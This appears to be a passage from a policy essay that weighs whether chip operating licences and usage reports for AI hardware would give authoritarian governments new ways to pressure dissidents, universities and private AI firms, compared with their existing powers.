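The smallest model in Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family, needs about 1 GB of memory on a phone, according to Google. A version with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs 6.7 GB when compressed, and one with 31 billion needs 17.5 GB. Long conversations take more. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, solves 48.2% of the tasks in a programming test called DeepSWE, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). 葉 (2026) reports in *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算* that it takes up about 20 GB and suits Apple computers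 with at least 32 GB of memory. It also works offline, so a user's questions don't pass through a firewall or reach a provider.

Such models are somewhat behind the best. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months before, though developers often tune small models to do well on tests, so the real lag may be longer. The largest open-weight models are closer. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, as calculated in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

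A licensing scheme could keep a dissident from running the largest open models at full speed. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model in 25 GB of memory, but slowly. Holding the whole model in memory would take 11 H200s, at 141 GB each, and a standard server has only eight. But hardly any dissidents own that many H200s. They would have to rent them, and the state can already order the host to drop a customer.

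Extending licences to gaming GPUs wouldn't change this quickly. Aarne and Petrie point out that recalling the cards people already own would probably be impractical. New restrictions would therefore do little to stop anyone who had a card or could buy one second-hand.

The police have much better tools than chip controls to use against this group. They can arrest a laptop's owner, or take the laptop and read what is on it, as the Russian authorities did with Pivovarov's phone. Even when a dissident relies on a hosted chatbot, a chip's usage report would add little, because the provider's logs contain the dissident's questions.

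### Universities share their chips

Most academic researchers use few chips at a time. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), academic AI researchers typically had access to about four GPUs at once, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Australian research institutions average 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

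These researchers already need someone's permission. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted 87 academic clusters. Ten are only for particular research groups, 12 require a peer-reviewed proposal from most applicants, and nine accept a simple request. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster that checks users through a national login system and queues their requests for approval. In a democracy these are sensible ways to share scarce equipment, but a government that controls its universities could use the same queue to exclude someone.

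A state could punish a researcher more precisely by having a cluster's administrators close that person's account than by using a chip licence. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a cluster to which 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs over ten days. Chemistry and chemical engineering reserved 61% of the GPU time, and sociology reserved 1.6%. If a ministry stopped some of those chips to punish a sociologist, it would mostly hurt chemists, and the scheduling software would move the sociologist's jobs to the chips that still worked.

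Large Chinese university clusters are centralised too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Zhiyuan-1 runs on Huawei's Kunpeng servers and Ascend accelerators, and researchers apply for computing time through one university portal, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei Unveil “Zhiyuan-1”*. Huawei (2026) describes clusters of a thousand Ascend cards, both on site and in the cloud. Fudan University's platform offers 1,000 parallel GPUs, according to Shine's *Fudan launches largest cloud computing research platform*, and Alibaba Cloud hosts its AI section in Inner Mongolia (China Daily's *AI platform to boost scientific research*). To cut off a laboratory at either university, officials could go to the university's leaders or, at Fudan, to Alibaba.

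Smaller clusters may fall outside a licensing scheme. A laboratory at XJTLU, a joint Chinese-British university in Suzhou, has 65 GPUs of its own, and at least 62 of them are gaming cards. If the scheme exempted consumer GPUs, a ministry could withhold licences for at most three of the laboratory's GPUs.

That leaves institutions that own data-centre accelerators and have leaders who would protect a researcher. They might be private universities, or public ones with some tradition of independence. The state can cut their funding or replace their leaders, but both are slow and people notice. A licence would give the ministry a new way to pressure them.

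### Private firms have the most to lose

AI companies use computing on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs (Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). China's first domestically made cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards debuted publicly in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

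If a company rents AI chips, the state can act through its cloud provider. If the company owns its data centres, officials can still fine it, investigate its taxes, withhold a permit or detain its executives. These measures affect the whole company and tend to become public. An operating licence for chips would allow a smaller penalty. A ministry could warn a company by letting the licences for 1,000 of its 100,000 chips lapse for a month before renewing them, which would temporarily cut its computing capacity by 1%.

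Cutting off some of a company's chips would not stop a particular project, because the company could move the project to its remaining chips. To stop one project, officials would need to threaten a much larger cut and then find out whether the company had complied. Signed usage reports would help them check compliance, so licences and reports are more powerful together than either is alone.

| Group | Computing it uses | Main powers the state has now | What an operating licence would add | What a usage report would add |
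|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | A phone, a hosted chatbot or a model of roughly 1 to 20 GB | Arrest, seizure of devices, blocking, account records | Almost nothing if consumer chips are exempt | Little, because providers' logs contain more |
| Universities | Often a few GPUs per researcher on a shared cluster | Funding, appointments, closing accounts | Pressure on institutions that own their chips | Evidence of what a laboratory trained |
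| Private firms | Thousands to millions of accelerators, owned or rented | Permits, fines, arrest of executives, cloud cut-off | Small, reversible cuts inside private data centres | A check on whether the firm kept a promise |

### Reasons to think little would change

Aarne and Petrie argue that chip verification would not add much to states' surveillance powers, because information technology already makes surveillance relatively easy for a state determined to do it. This is convincing as it applies to dissidents, since the proposed controls wouldn't cover their phones and laptops.

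*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns more strongly that on-chip governance would at least put a compulsory security weakness in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst would let the government watch all the AI computing on those chips. The worst case assumes a chip that inspects its owner's work and reports on it without the owner's permission, which a flexHEG device is supposed to make impossible. But a government that builds its own chips could leave out that protection. The paper also notes that sophisticated models already run on consumer hardware, which limits how many people even the worst design could watch.

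A licence also has limited practical advantages over existing powers. With 30-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, a refusal to renew takes 15 days on average to stop a chip, while police can carry a server out of a building in an afternoon and a cloud company can disconnect a tenant in minutes. Shorter licences would act sooner but would bring honest owners more renewals and more faults. Licences are imprecise because they identify machines rather than the people using them. Each refusal costs almost nothing, but the state first has to pay for a registry, a licensing office and chips that resist tampering.

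Chip controls would let officials quietly stop machines in a private building without sending anyone there or getting help from anyone inside, which they can't easily do today. They can already disconnect a cloud tenant quietly, and they can raid a private data centre openly. How much the controls add depends on how often a government wants to act against an owner who won't cooperate but whom it would rather not raid.

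### Cheap tools and growing dependence

The opposing argument is that governments use a tool more often when it is easier to use. An official may decide that a mildly troublesome laboratory isn't worth the paperwork and possible news coverage of a raid, but removing 64 device IDs from a renewal list is much less trouble. Chip controls would then mainly endanger people the state now leaves alone, because it would raid or arrest its most serious opponents anyway.

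*How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay republished by Diendan, similarly argues that digital tools let a government watch more people with far fewer resources, because software can read text messages that the government would otherwise have to pay people to read.

Losing chips may also hurt more each year. The report on the Austrian humanities cluster describes routine dependence on GPU computing well beyond its original use in large simulations. The cluster's users rely on it to read old handwriting, classify images and work with language models, and many don't think of themselves as users of high-performance computing. Huawei says that AI has transformed more than 500 courses at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and that the computing platform there has been over 90% busy for years. As a supplier, Huawei has reasons to play up demand, but a cluster that is 90% busy would have to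 drop about 11% of its work if it lost a fifth of its chips.

No one seems to have measured how much losing access to AI for a month would harm a researcher or a company. The harm is probably small for a historian who can wait and large for a company that sells an AI service. Companies can depend less on licensed chips by keeping older ones that need no licence, at least until those wear out.

### Do new tools of repression replace old ones?

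Research on digital surveillance gives some reason to doubt that chip controls would make repression milder by leading governments to use chip licences instead of prison.

In the Chinese counties that Xu studied, digital surveillance partly replaced spending on public goods, but it led to more arrests of activists.

The Diendan essay reports a similar pattern across countries. Autocracies that increased their digital repression also tended to increase torture and killings of opponents, which suggests that digital tools help the police choose targets. But the correlation could also arise because governments that feel threatened increase both digital repression and violence. Carter and Carter's work on Huawei equipment is somewhat less vulnerable to that problem, and it also found that arrests for political content rose in autocracies alongside filtering and shutdowns.

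Other scholars see more of a shift away from terror. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman's account of "informational autocrats", who stay in power by manipulating information rather than by terrorizing people. The two views are compatible, since a government could give up mass terror and still arrest more of the people it singles out.

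None of this research is about refusing people computing power. In Xu's theory, surveillance leads to more arrests because the state learns who its opponents are, but a chip licence reveals nothing about anyone's opinions. Refusing one is a punishment, like a fine, and a ministry with that power might well use it instead of a funding cut or a tax investigation. A usage report does provide information, but only about what a chip did, which is rarely a good guide to what its owner believes.

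The evidence suggests that licences would not replace arrests, because most of the people a government arrests don't own clusters. It doesn't settle whether licences would replace milder pressure on universities and firms or add to it. Officials would probably use licences in place of some existing pressure, because they are easier, and also in some cases that they now ignore.

### Threats that nobody carries out

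Scholars often count threats as repression. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* defines state repression to include both threatened and actual measures. The Diendan essay notes that people change their behaviour when they assume the state is watching them, even without physical force.

A simple model shows when a threat to withhold licences would work. Suppose a project is worth *V* to a company, losing its chips would cost it *L*, and it thinks the project has a probability *p* of leading to a licence refusal. The company should drop the project if the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is greater than *V*.

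Suppose a hypothetical company expects to make 2 million yuan from a project and would lose 100 million if its chips stopped for a month. It should give up the project if it sees more than a 2% chance of a refusal. If the company comes to depend on AI twice as much, the loss rises to 200 million and the threshold falls to 1%, so the ministry's threat becomes twice as effective without the ministry doing anything.

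The same calculation applies to threats the state can already make. If losing its business permit would cost this company a billion yuan, even a 0.2% chance should deter it. By that measure, the threat is ten times as strong as a month without chips. But managers may reasonably doubt that officials would close a successful company, with all its jobs, over one project. A month without chips would be easier to believe, because the ministry could impose it quietly and end it whenever it liked.

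Silence limits the threat, however, because other companies learn nothing from a refusal that looks like a technical fault. The ministry would want the industry, but not the public, to know about its refusals, so it would have to rely on hints and rumours, which are hard to control. Companies might overreact and drop harmless projects that the government wanted them to pursue.

### The price of frightening researchers and firms

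That overreaction is one form of the "digital dictator's dilemma," an idea that Global Policy's *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* traces to the late 2000s. In models of this dilemma, leaving new technology unrestricted risks unrest, while restricting it risks economic and political damage, so the ruler looks for a level of control in between.

China's treatment of Alibaba gives a rough idea of how large the damage can be. Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value in the two years after the authorities stopped Ant Group's listing in late 2020. Part of the fall was due to a slowing economy and American threats to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. But investors clearly saw the affair as more than a quarrel between Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, and his regulators. Xi's meeting with Ma and other business leaders in 2025 suggests that the government came to see the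 loss of confidence as a problem.

Chip licences might frighten investors less, because a refusal wouldn't make headlines. Lenders and senior engineers would still hear about it, and they would know that every other data centre in the country ran on the same terms. A bank that lends against a cluster would have to allow for the risk that the ministry stops it from running, and an engineer with offers from abroad could take one. There is little direct evidence on how many researchers or companies leave a country because of digital repression, so it is hard to say at what point this would worry a government.

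A government would lose more by acting against some targets than others. If it is competing in AI, it has strong reasons to leave its leading developers alone, and they also have the best connections. A mid-sized firm or a provincial university lacks that protection and those connections, and its troubles would do much less harm to the country's standing in AI. A government without an AI industry of its own would have fewer researchers to drive away. It would also have fewer private clusters to control, and the foreign cloud companies that built its data centres could decide not to build the next one there.
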